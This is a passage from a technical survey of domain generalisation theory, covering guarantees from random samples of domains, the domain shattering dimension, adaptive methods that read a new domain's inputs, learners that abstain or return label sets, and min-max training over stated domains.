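for some constant $c$, once $m$ is at least the VC dimension. When the coins are nearly fair, halving the error takes four times as many domains.

Their experiments used Coloured MNIST with many more domains than usual. For each training domain, they drew the probability that colour disagrees with the label uniformly between 0 and 1. In the test domain this probability was one half. They compared pooled ERM with several other methods, including IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues' method for learning features whose relation to the label is stable:

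| Training domains | Accuracy of pooled ERM | Accuracy of IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% |

With 192 domains, pooled ERM gets close to 75% accuracy, the most any predictor can achieve on these noisy labels. Four of the other methods in the comparison are within 0.3 points of ERM. This fits the theory that no general method scales better than ERM.

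However, the test is easy. One half is the midpoint of the range the training domains come from, so with many training domains, the training mixture has almost the same relation between colour and label as the test domain. Ordinary uniform convergence could therefore explain most of the result.

A better sample of domains explains only part of the improvement. In the two-bit version of this experiment, with four random domains and unlimited data, pooled ERM picks the shape rule or an equally good one 11 times out of 12, and its expected accuracy is 72.9%. Unlucky draws therefore account for about 2 of the 8 points by which the real networks fell short of 75%. Wang, Wu and Zhang used 7,000 images per domain, so the networks with 192 domains also had 48 times as many training images as those with four.

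### From the average to nearly all domains

Li and colleagues convert a bound $A$ on the average risk across domains into a bound that holds for most domains. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, a new domain has a risk of at most $A + \sqrt{(1-\kappa)A/\kappa}$. Markov's inequality gives the simpler bound $A/\kappa$, which is smaller than theirs whenever theirs is below 100%. For example, when $A = 1\%$ and $\kappa = 5\%$, their bound is 45% and Markov's is 20%.

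Dwork and colleagues seek a guarantee for nearly all domains from the start. Their only assumption about how domains are related is that the class contains a single predictor whose risk on every domain is below the tolerated error rate $\tau$ by some margin.

Pooled ERM can fail at this task even with infinitely many domains. In one of the paper's examples, where the error threshold is 30%, it selects a predictor with 0% error in half of the domains and 50% in the rest over one with 30% in every domain.

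Their algorithm picks the predictor whose largest training error over the domains is smallest:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \max_{i} \hat{R}_{D_i}(h)$$

In the two-bit example, the colour rule still has the lower average risk when $Q$ produces the test domain 10% of the time, so pooled ERM becomes more likely to pick it as the number of domains grows. Min-max training stops picking the colour rule once the sample includes a domain with misleading colours, and 29 random domains have a 95% chance of including at least one. With only the original two training domains, min-max training would also pick the colour rule, because colour's largest error there is 20% and shape's is 25%.

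### The domain shattering dimension

The number of domains that min-max training needs depends on how freely the predictors can succeed in some domains while failing in others. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the *domain shattering dimension*. Given a threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$, a class of predictors *shatters* a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some predictor in the class has a risk below $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain in the first group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

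Take the sixteen rules with $\tau = 30\%$ and $\alpha = 4\%$, so that success means a risk below 26% and failure a risk above 30%. The class shatters the set made up of training domain 1 and the test domain:

| Rule | Training domain 1 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 25%, success | 25%, success |
| Colour | 10%, success | 90%, failure |
| Reversed colour | 90%, failure | 10%, success |
| Always $+1$ | 50%, failure | 50%, failure |

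It does not shatter the two training domains, which are so alike that no rule succeeds in the first and fails in the second. The dimension for the three domains is therefore 2.

The dimension stays at 2 if we add a domain for every possible rate of agreement between colour and label, from 0% to 100%. The risk of each rule is a linear function of this rate, so among any three domains, no rule can fail in the outer two and succeed in the middle one. An infinite family of domains can therefore have a small dimension, in this case smaller than the class's VC dimension of 4.

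If $d$ is the domain shattering dimension, the main theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains on which the min-max predictor has a risk above $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d\,\ln^2 m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

The proof treats each predictor as a labelling of domains, with 0 for success, 1 for failure, and no label when the risk lies between $\tau-\alpha$ and $\tau$. Since the class contains a predictor that succeeds on every domain by a small margin, the min-max predictor succeeds on all training domains, provided each has enough data to estimate risks accurately. A predictor that fails on a large share of $Q$ is unlikely to succeed on all $m$ training domains. The proof then draws a ghost sample of domains, counts the different labellings and applies a union bound. The missing labels make the counting harder, which produces the squared logarithm.

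The share of failed domains shrinks roughly as $1/m$, while the deviation of the average risk shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The first rate is faster because the learner only has to rule out predictors that fail too often, and a single failure rules one out. For sixteen rules and unlimited data per domain, 55 random domains are enough for 95% confidence that the chosen rule exceeds the threshold on at most 10% of domains. Estimating the average risk of all sixteen rules to within 10 points takes about 320 domains. With only three domains, the chosen rule could still fail on 85% of new ones.

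The dependence on $d$ is close to the best possible. To prove a lower bound, Dwork and colleagues give each of $d$ shattered domains a partner, made by reversing its labels and mixing in easy examples that every predictor in the class gets right. No predictor can do well on both a domain and its partner. At the values above, its risk on at least one of them is 27.1% or more. For each pair, a coin toss decides which of the two occurs in $Q$. A learner that has not seen that domain can only guess which one it is, and is wrong half the time on average. Any algorithm must therefore allow a failure share of order $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/m$. This bound holds for a threshold slightly stricter than $\tau$, and only after adding the partner domains to the family.

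The domain shattering dimension is at most of order $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})\ln(1/\alpha)$, so every class with finite VC dimension can meet this criterion with enough random domains, as long as it contains a predictor that is good enough everywhere. The dimension does grow in proportion to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ for some classes, such as threshold rules on a line, which have VC dimension 1. If the labels in a domain alternate along the line, the risk rises and falls slightly as the threshold moves, and different patterns of alternation let the rules shatter several domains by a small margin. But if the domains fall into a few groups, and each predictor's risk is nearly the same across the domains in a group, the dimension is at most the number of groups.

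Nobody knows the dimension for a neural network and a set of real hospitals, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to compute. A developer can test a finished predictor without knowing the dimension. If the predictor meets the threshold at all 59 hospitals in a random sample not used in training, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses the threshold at no more than 5% of hospitals. This requires enough slides from each sampled hospital to measure the predictor's risk there accurately.

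### Minimising a quantile of the risk

In *quantile risk minimisation*, Eastwood and colleagues fix a share $q$ and look for the predictor that keeps its risk at or below the lowest possible threshold in that share of domains.

For any one predictor, the only thing that matters about a domain is the risk there. The unknown distribution over domains thus reduces to a distribution of numbers between 0 and 1, and the training domains supply $m$ draws from it. The algorithm fits a curve to these draws and minimises the estimated quantile. If the curve is a normal distribution, the quantity to minimise is

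$$\hat{\mu}_h + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,\hat{\sigma}_h$$

where $\hat{\mu}_h$ and $\hat{\sigma}_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training risks, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the $q$-quantile of the standard normal distribution.

On the original two training domains of the two-bit example, this method can choose the shape rule, unlike pooled ERM and min-max training, because it uses the difference in colour's reliability between the domains. The colour rule has risks of 10% and 20%, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. At $q = 95\%$ its estimated quantile is 26.6%, compared with 25% for shape, whose risk does not vary. The method switches from colour to shape when $q$ exceeds about 92%.

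The choice is right, but the estimate behind it is poor. It predicts that colour's risk will exceed 26.6% in only one domain in twenty, and it gives no indication of a domain where the risk is 90%. Two numbers provide almost no information about the tail of a distribution, so the figure comes mainly from assuming a normal curve. Without such an assumption, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound for estimated distributions, allows the estimated share of domains below a given risk to be wrong by 78 percentage points with three domains, the same error that Hoeffding's inequality allows.

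### When nobody has drawn the domains at random

All these guarantees assume that domains are drawn at random, and real collections of domains seldom are. Hospitals join a study because they have digital scanners, staff to label slides or a connection with the researchers. The domains of PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and it is hard to name a population of styles from which these four would be a random sample. Dwork and colleagues say their work was inspired by the problem of bringing research from well-funded medical centres to communities without access to them. A sample of such centres is not a random sample of the places where the results should apply.

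If the training domains come from a distribution $Q'$ and new ones from $Q$, the earlier problem recurs at the level of domains. The theorems bound the risk under $Q'$, but nothing in the data bounds the difference between $Q'$ and $Q$. A density ratio can help, as it did for single examples. If every kind of hospital is at most three times as common under $Q$ as under $Q'$, a predictor that fails at 5% of hospitals under $Q'$ fails at no more than 15% under $Q$. The ratio is infinite for a kind of hospital in use that could never have joined the study. Suppose 60% of a country's hospitals are large and 40% are small, and the training hospitals are a random sample of the large ones. A guarantee of at most 5% failures then applies only to large hospitals, and the national failure rate could be as high as 43%.

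The relevant sample size is the number of independent draws at the level where the new domain differs. Treating each patient as a domain, as Blanchard and colleagues did, turns a handful of hospitals into thousands of domains. This is valid for predictions about new patients at the same hospitals. It does not help with a new hospital, because patients who share a scanner and a laboratory are not independent draws from the patients of all hospitals. The same problem arises with hospitals that buy the same equipment and with camera traps in one forest.

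In some applications, a developer can make the assumption true by drawing the training domains at random. A health service could choose its training hospitals by lottery, and an ecologist could place cameras at random points in a reserve. Even then, the guarantee applies to the population at the time of the draw, and that population will change when hospitals get new scanners.

### The geometry of the space of domains

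In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that meta-distribution bounds treat domains as points with no structure, although domains are probability distributions, some close together and others far apart. This objection applies to the basic two-level bound but less to the theory as a whole, because the version for domains with similar risks and the domain shattering dimension both take similarity into account.

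Wang, Bai and colleagues' own bound modifies the confidence term. In the standard proof, exchanging one training domain for another changes the average risk over the training domains by at most $1/m$, because each risk lies between 0 and 1. Their bound replaces this limit with one based on the Wasserstein distance between the two domains, measured on a network's features. Their assumptions ensure that domains a small distance apart have similar risks.

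They bound the distance by way of the average domain, $\nu$. They assume that $\nu$ covers every domain, and write $C$ for the largest value, over domains, of the mean squared density ratio between the domain and $\nu$. They also assume that the feature space has positive *Ricci curvature*, which means roughly that it curves inwards like the surface of a sphere. If the curvature, which here also takes account of how $\nu$ spreads over the space, is at least $K$, a theorem of Lott and Villani implies that no domain is further than $\sqrt{2(C-1)/K}$ from $\nu$. Exchanging a domain therefore changes the average by at most

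$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{m}\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{K}}$$

The resulting confidence term still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, but it is smaller when domains resemble their average or the curvature is large. It improves on the ordinary limit of $1/m$ only if $K$ is more than eight times $C-1$. The paper presents a separate confidence term for domains as an advance on the 2024 bound of Gouk and colleagues, but the 2022 version of that bound already had one. The error described above removed it from the 2024 version.

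Wang, Bai and colleagues trained networks whose features lie on a set of spheres, and varied the radius to change the curvature, which is higher for smaller spheres. On PACS, Office-Home and a collection of digits, higher curvature mostly went with a smaller difference between the error in the new domain and the training error. There was no clear relation when photographs were the new domain in PACS. The difference can also shrink because the training error rises, so a smaller difference does not always mean a lower error in the new domain.

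High curvature is an advantage only if the classifier can still separate the classes without becoming steeper. Halving all distances in a feature space multiplies its curvature by four without changing which features carry information about the label. A classifier must then be twice as steep to make the same predictions, but the bound holds steepness fixed. The theorem also assumes that each input has the same label in every domain, so it does not apply to the two-bit example, where the relation between colour and label changes.

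## Predictors that read the new domain's inputs, abstain or return several answers

So far, every predictor has given the same answer to the same input in every domain. On some problems, no such predictor is accurate. Suppose each domain has a number $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its inputs are spread evenly between $\theta - 1$ and $\theta + 1$, and the label is 1 when $x$ exceeds $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. An input between 0 and 1 then has label 1 if $\theta = 0$ and label 0 if $\theta = 1$. Half of the inputs in each domain lie in this range, and a fixed predictor gets each of them wrong for one of the two values of $\theta$. Its average error across domains is therefore at least 25%, however many domains it was trained on.

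A rule can do much better by averaging the domain's other inputs and predicting 1 for any input above the average. With $t$ unlabelled inputs, the average is close to $\theta$ and the expected error is about $0.23/\sqrt{t}$, or 2.3% with 100 inputs.

Such a rule needs no labels from the new domain, and the developer can train it before knowing which domain that will be. But it needs a batch of the new domain's inputs before it can answer well, so a hospital would have to collect some slides first.

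### Marginal transfer learning

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011) proposed a general method of this kind. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) extends its theory and tests it on more data. The predictor is a function $f(P, x)$ of the domain's input distribution $P$ and a single input $x$. In practice, the observed inputs stand in for $P$.

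The method needs a way to compare domains as well as inputs. A *kernel* is a function that measures similarity. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Blanchard and colleagues multiply a kernel for distributions by a kernel for inputs:

$$K\big((P,x),(P',x')\big) = K_{\text{dom}}(P,P')\,K_{\text{in}}(x,x')$$

To compute $K_{\text{dom}}$, they represent each distribution by its *mean embedding* $\Psi(P)$, the average of a kernel function centred on each of its inputs, and apply a Gaussian to the distance between two embeddings:

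$$K_{\text{dom}}(P,P') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\Psi(P)-\Psi(P')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With a suitable kernel, two different distributions never have the same embedding, so no information about the inputs is lost.

With $m$ training domains and $k$ examples from each, the method then minimises the training loss plus a penalty on complicated functions:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell\big(f(\hat{P}_i, x_{ij}), y_{ij}\big) + \lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$$

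The result is a weighted sum over the training examples. Each example's influence on a new prediction is proportional to the similarity between its domain and the new domain. If $K_{\text{dom}}$ is 1 for every pair of domains, all domains count equally and the method becomes pooled ERM with a penalty. If it is 0 for every pair of different domains, the method trains a separate predictor for each domain, and the training examples have no influence on predictions in a new domain.

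The theory assumes that domains are drawn at random from a meta-distribution. Let $R_Q(f)$ be the average risk when $f$ knows each new domain's input distribution exactly. For Gaussian kernels and a bounded loss that changes smoothly enough with the prediction, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $f$ of norm at most $B$:

$$\big|\hat{R}(f) - R_Q(f)\big| \le C\left[B\sqrt{\frac{\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{k}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right]$$

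The constant $C$ depends on the kernels and the loss. The first term depends on the number of examples per domain, not on the total, so unlike pooled ERM, this method needs enough inputs from each domain to estimate that domain's distribution.

Blanchard and colleagues derive *universal consistency* from this bound: the average risk tends to the lowest that any function of $P$ and $x$ can achieve, as $m$ and $k$ grow at compatible rates and the penalty shrinks slowly enough. This holds for every meta-distribution on a compact input space if the kernels are rich enough. The number of inputs from the new domain must also grow, because the theorem assumes that domain's distribution is known.

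The lowest average risk may still be well above the best risk in each domain. The two are equal if a domain's input distribution determines its labelling rule, as in the interval example, where the inputs determine $\theta$ and $\theta$ determines the labels.

### Comparisons with pooling

Blanchard and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that meet the condition. Each domain is an ellipse of points, rotated by a random angle within a 90-degree range, and the label depends on which side of the long axis a point lies. All the ellipses have the same centre, so the average input gives no clue to the rotation. The error rates of marginal transfer learning were:

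| Examples per domain | 16 domains | 64 domains | 256 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.0% | 33.1% | 31.7% |
| 32 | 30.4% | 29.3% | 23.9% |
| 256 | 23.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

With eight examples per domain, increasing the number of domains sixteenfold lowered the error by only 4 points, which fits the bound. Pooling had an error of about 50% throughout, which is surprisingly poor because a fixed vertical line through the centre should beat guessing on data like these at every rotation in the range. The advantage over a well-tuned pooled predictor may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest.

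On real data, the gains from marginal transfer learning varied. In one task, it predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, with each patient as a domain. With 35 training patients and 84 recordings from each, its root-mean-square error was 7.0 points on the symptom scale, while the error for pooling stayed above 11 in every setting. With ten patients, it had little or no advantage. On the blood-cell task that motivated the method, its error with 20 training patients was 8.6% to 8.7%, against 9.3% to 9.5% for pooling. Blanchard and colleagues note that the inputs do not fully determine the best rule in these applications.

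### Reading the colours of a new domain

In the two-bit example, the inputs contain a clue to how reliable colour is. If colour matches the label with probability $c$ and shape does so 75% of the time, the two bits agree with probability

$$a = 0.75c + 0.25(1-c) = 0.25 + 0.5c$$

so $c = 2a - 0.5$. In the test domain, the bits agree on 30% of inputs, which implies that colour is right only 10% of the time. An adaptive rule could follow colour when agreement is above 62.5%, follow shape when it is between 37.5% and 62.5%, and reverse colour when it is lower. Its error in the test domain would be 10%. A few hundred unlabelled images are enough to estimate the agreement rate for this purpose.

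A learner cannot discover this rule from the original two training domains alone. In those domains, colour is right 90% of the time when agreement is 70%, and 80% of the time when it is 65%. A straight line through these two points happens to give the correct 10% at an agreement of 30%, but a curve that levels off at 80% fits the training data equally well and implies that colour remains reliable. The colour rule is also the best rule in both training domains, so adapting would not reduce a learner's 0-1 loss there. With many random domains covering a wide range of agreement rates, a learner could use labelled examples to learn when to reverse the colour rule.

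Even then, it would depend on shape being equally reliable everywhere. Colour and shape also agree 30% of the time in a domain where colour is right 90% of the time and shape only 25%. That domain has the same inputs as the test domain but the opposite labels. By the two-worlds argument, any predictor that reads only inputs has error rates on these two domains that add up to 100%. If both domains can occur, marginal transfer learning is still consistent, but the lowest average risk it approaches is correspondingly high.

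### Later methods

Universal consistency gives no convergence rate, so it does not establish how many domains are enough. Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, obtain a rate under stronger assumptions. They assume that, up to random noise, a linear operator maps the mean embedding of a domain's inputs to the best predictor for that domain under squared loss. Their algorithm fits a predictor to each training domain and then learns the operator from these predictors. Each domain can have its own kernel, whereas the original method uses one kernel on inputs for all domains.

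The excess risk then shrinks at a rate between $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $1/m$, depending on the problem. However, the bound contains the factor $\ln(4/\delta)/\delta^2$, which is about 1,750 at 95% confidence, so it shows how the excess risk scales but gives no usable number for a few dozen hospitals. Linearity is also restrictive because, in the two-bit example, the best prediction depends on the agreement rate through a ratio, which a linear operator can only approximate.

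In *Context is Environment* (2023), Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues replace the kernels with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They call the method in-context risk minimisation (ICRM). During training, the transformer receives a sequence of images from one domain and predicts each image's label from that image and the earlier ones, without the earlier images' labels. On a new domain, it uses the images it has already received as context. Gupta and colleagues argue that a summary such as a mean embedding can dilute the information in a single earlier image, while a transformer can pick out the images most relevant to the current one.

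Their theory first describes the ideal predictor under this training objective. With no context, it is the same as the best pooled predictor. With unlimited context from a training domain, it matches the best predictor for that domain, provided the context reveals everything relevant about the domain.

For new domains, the theorem assumes that the features of each label follow a Gaussian distribution. Unlabelled images can then reveal two clusters, but not which label each cluster has. This ambiguity is resolved by comparing the new domain's label frequencies, means and covariances with those of the training domains and of copies of them with the labels swapped. If the closest match is a training domain, some in-context algorithm predicts optimally, but the theorem does not apply if the closest match is a swapped copy.

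A similar comparison would fail in the two-bit example. If colour and shape agree 30% of the time, a learner could conclude that colour is right 10% of the time and shape 75%, or that colour is right 90% of the time and shape 25%. The second pair of reliabilities is closer to that of training domain 1, so the learner would follow colour. But the first pair is the true one, so the learner would be wrong 90% of the time.

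Gupta and colleagues compared ICRM with pooled ERM on four image collections. The last column of the table gives a control in which the training sequences mixed images from all domains:

| Test accuracy on new domains | Pooled ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 images | Mixed sequences, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated digits, new angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
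| Tumour slides, new hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Photographs, new corruptions | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The gain on handwriting and rotated digits comes from reading the new domain's inputs. It disappears without that context and mostly disappears when the training sequences mix domains. Providing 100 images of context raised accuracy for the lowest-scoring writer from 59.8% to 70.6%.

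The larger gain on tumour slides must have another cause, because it appears even with no context at test time, when the theory predicts no difference from pooled ERM. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context produces better image features. The transformer alone does not explain the gain, since the same architecture trained without context reached only 50.1% on the slides.

Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. TENT adjusts a trained network on new images to make its answers more confident. In tests, it raised accuracy on the tumour slides from 67.9% to 89.4% but reduced it on the corrupted photographs from 31.7% to about 2%.

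### Refusing some inputs

A predictor that adapts still has to answer when the new inputs are unlike anything in training. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow it to abstain. In their model, *PQ learning*, the learner has labelled examples from a training distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from an arbitrary distribution $Q$. It returns a predictor $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which $h$ will answer. The model requires two quantities to be small:

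$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \text{ is wrong}\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[x \notin S\big]$$

The learner makes few errors in the new domain and rarely abstains on inputs like those in training. There is no fixed limit on how often it abstains in the new domain, and it may abstain on every input if $Q$ is completely different from $P$.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that one rule in the class gives the correct label for every input in both distributions. It works as follows:

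1. Train $h$ by ERM on the labelled examples, which gives a predictor with no training errors.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, counting only inputs that $h$ still answers.
3. Refuse all inputs on which the two rules disagree, and repeat until no such rule remains.

The correct rule agrees with $h$ on all the training examples, so it is always a candidate in step 2. When the algorithm stops, the correct rule therefore disagrees with $h$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs that $h$ answers. This limits the errors without any new labels. The algorithm also never refuses a training example, and a uniform convergence argument extends this to most fresh inputs from $P$.

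For example, suppose ERM picks the colour rule in the earlier variant with perfect colours, and in the test domain colour matches the label only 10% of the time while shape always does. The shape rule agrees with the colour rule on all the training data but disagrees on 90% of the test inputs, so Rejectron abstains on that 90%. It answers the other 10%, where both rules give the correct label.

With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples and a class of VC dimension $d$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the refusal rate on $P$ is at most $\varepsilon^*$ and the error rate on $Q$ at most $2\varepsilon^*$, where

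$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For $d = 4$ and $n = 20{,}000$, this allows 13% refusals and 26% errors at 95% confidence. Ordinary learning without label noise has an error of order $d/n$, up to logarithms, but here a rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$ is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

The method must examine the new inputs together because each may look normal on its own. For example, an adversary who finds one image that $h$ gets wrong can submit it thousands of times, which is detectable only from the whole batch. One version of the guarantee holds when the adversary knows $h$ and chooses the whole batch.

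The refusal rate in the new domain is at most the rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of inputs. For images from a new scanner, that distance could be close to 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning when the training data underrepresent some people, because the refusals may mainly affect those people. They recommend collecting more varied data instead.

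Label noise and changed labels weaken the guarantee. If the best rule has error up to $\eta$ on both distributions, no algorithm can in general keep errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. In the original two-bit example, $\eta$ is 25% and its square root is 50%, so the guarantee is of little use. All four inputs in that example occur in training, so none of them stands out as unfamiliar.

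Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, state the cost of changed labels more precisely. Take the rule with the lowest total error on the two distributions, with errors $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_Q$, and let $r$ be the lowest training error in the class. If the learner may refuse a share $\rho$ of training inputs, its error on the new inputs it answers is at most

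$$\lambda_Q + \frac{\lambda_P + r}{\rho} + \varepsilon$$

With all three errors at 1% and $\rho = 10\%$, this is 21% plus $\varepsilon$. Allowing more refusals lowers the bound.

### Refusing a whole domain

In *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning), the learner either rejects the new domain as a whole or accepts it and returns a predictor with error at most $\varepsilon$ there. The learner must accept when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, which rules out a learner that always rejects. Under the basic definition, it may reject if the two distributions differ even slightly. A tolerant version requires it to accept when they are close.

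Any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner that rejects the new domain if the PQ learner would refuse too many of its inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves the converse when the training distribution can be anything. A TDS learner that rejects a domain has distinguished the new sample from a training sample. The paper's method turns this into a weak test for single inputs and applies it repeatedly to divide the input space into regions. The resulting PQ learner refuses inputs from regions that are almost exclusive to the new domain and answers in regions where the TDS learner accepts. It can give any answer in regions that are rare in the new domain, because they can add little error.

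The equivalence implies that PQ learning of *halfspaces*, the rules that split the input space with a flat boundary, is at least as hard as a long-standing problem widely believed to have no efficient algorithm. TDS learning of halfspaces must be equally hard. Rejectron avoids this difficulty only by assuming that ERM is easy to carry out.

When the training inputs have a known, regular distribution such as a Gaussian, there are efficient algorithms that need no assumption about the new inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives one for networks with a single hidden layer, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues give one for many other classes that abstains on individual inputs. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for halfspaces under any training distribution, but it must be able to request labels for inputs it chooses. None of these algorithms yet covers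 deep networks on photographs, whose distribution nobody can write down.

If labels may change too, the learner cannot promise a small error. The standard guarantee for an accepted domain is $\lambda + r + \varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the joint error from the distance-based bounds and $r$ is again the lowest training error in the class. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the middle term by measuring a predictor with a different quantity, the *shift multiaccuracy error*:

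$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \Big(\mathrm{dis}_T(h,f) - R_S(f)\Big)$$

It is small if $h$ disagrees on the new inputs with every rule in the class by little more than that rule's training error. Computing it requires no new labels. For the rule $f^*$ with the lowest joint error,

$$R_T(h) \le \mathrm{dis}_T(h,f^*) + R_T(f^*) \le \mathrm{SMAE}(h) + R_S(f^*) + R_T(f^*) = \mathrm{SMAE}(h) + \lambda$$

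In the two-bit example, this lowers the bound for the colour rule from 102.5% to 95%. A learner can also minimise the new quantity directly. The resulting predictor follows both bits when they agree and otherwise picks colour with probability 4/7 and shape with 3/7. Its bound is 65% and its test error is 62%. It does better than the colour rule but worse than a coin toss, because the bound still contains a joint error of 50%.

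A TDS learner could reject the test domain, where agreement is 30% instead of 67.5%. But it cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. If the test domain were the training mixture with every label reversed, the inputs would be the same, so the learner would have to accept, and the colour rule would be wrong 85% of the time. The guarantee would still hold, but only because the joint error would be 100%.

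### Returning several labels

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) lets the predictor return a set of possible labels. A label's *recall* in a domain is how often the set includes that label when it is correct. The predictor succeeds in a domain if every label's recall is at least, say, 90%. The aim is to succeed in nearly all domains drawn from a meta-distribution while keeping the sets small, since a predictor that always returns every label has perfect recall but is useless. Unlike the methods above, this one needs no inputs from the new domain, but its answers are less specific.

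To bound the share of failed domains, they define a VC dimension that counts the patterns of success and failure a class can produce across domains. For linear rules with two or more input features, this dimension is infinite if domains are unrestricted. This is consistent with the finite domain shattering dimension of Dwork and colleagues, which counts successes and failures only if a margin separates them. Here, a recall just above the target counts as a success and one just below it as a failure.

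Tsibulsky and colleagues obtain a finite dimension by assuming that the inputs for each label are Gaussian, with the same covariance in every domain up to scale. With $L$ labels and $d$ input features, a number of training domains of order

$$\frac{L^2\big(d + \ln(L/\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is then enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any linear rule that meets the recall target in all training domains misses it in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new ones.

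Their training method, SET-COVER, penalises unnecessary labels and gives more weight to any combination of domain and label whose recall is below the target. They compared it with pooled ERM and with a simpler method, robust conformal prediction. The latter takes the scores of a pooled classifier and sets a threshold for each label in each training domain. It then returns every label whose score passes the threshold of at least one domain. The table gives the share of new domains that met the 90% target, with the median size of the sets in brackets:

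| Data set | Pooled ERM | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides, new patients | 63% (1.0) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Satellite images, new areas and years | 8% (1.0) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Camera traps, new locations | 71% (1.0) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

The 93% on tumour slides is less useful than it looks because the predictor usually returns both possible labels (1.79 on average). SET-COVER gives a single answer far more often but misses the target for 29% of patients. The domains here are patients, so the result does not show how either method would do at a new hospital.

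In the two-bit example, the smallest sets that reach 90% recall in both training domains contain one label when shape and colour agree and both labels when they conflict. Recall is 97.5% in training domain 1 and 95% in training domain 2. In the test domain, the predictor returns both labels for 70% of inputs, but recall is only 77.5% because shape and colour are more often wrong at the same time.

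## Worst-case guarantees over a stated set of domains

A worst-case guarantee applies to a stated set of domains and doesn't require domains to be drawn at random. The learner looks for the predictor whose largest risk over the set is smallest. The guarantee then holds for every domain in the set, however unusual, but not for domains outside it.

### Mixtures of the training domains

The simplest set consists of the training domains themselves. Min-max training on this set has several names. In *agnostic federated learning*, institutions or users train a shared model together, and each one's data is a domain. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, applies the same objective to groups within a data set. Theorists study this objective under the name *multi-distribution learning*.

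The guarantee also covers every mixture of the training domains, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i R_{D_i}(h) \;\le\; \max_i R_{D_i}(h) \qquad \text{for } \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

A worst-case guarantee helps when the proportions of the domains change. Suppose one small hospital supplies 2% of the slides. Rule A is wrong on 60% of that hospital's slides and 1% of the rest, while rule B is wrong on 3% everywhere. Pooled ERM picks rule A because its error on the pooled slides is lower, at about 2.2%. Min-max training picks rule B because its highest error at any hospital is 3%, compared with 60% for rule A. If the small hospital later supplies half of the slides, rule A's error rises to 30.5% and rule B's stays at 3%.

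A single difficult domain can also determine the maximum error. If one hospital's diagnoses are so unreliable that no rule gets below 30% error there, two rules that reach 30% are equally good under min-max training, even if one has 2% error at the other hospitals and the other has 25%.

In the two-bit example, min-max training on the two training domains still picks the colour rule. This is the correct choice for the stated set, because no rule has an error below colour's 20% in training domain 2. Colour is right 80% to 90% of the time in every mixture of the two training domains but not in the test domain, so the test domain is outside the set.

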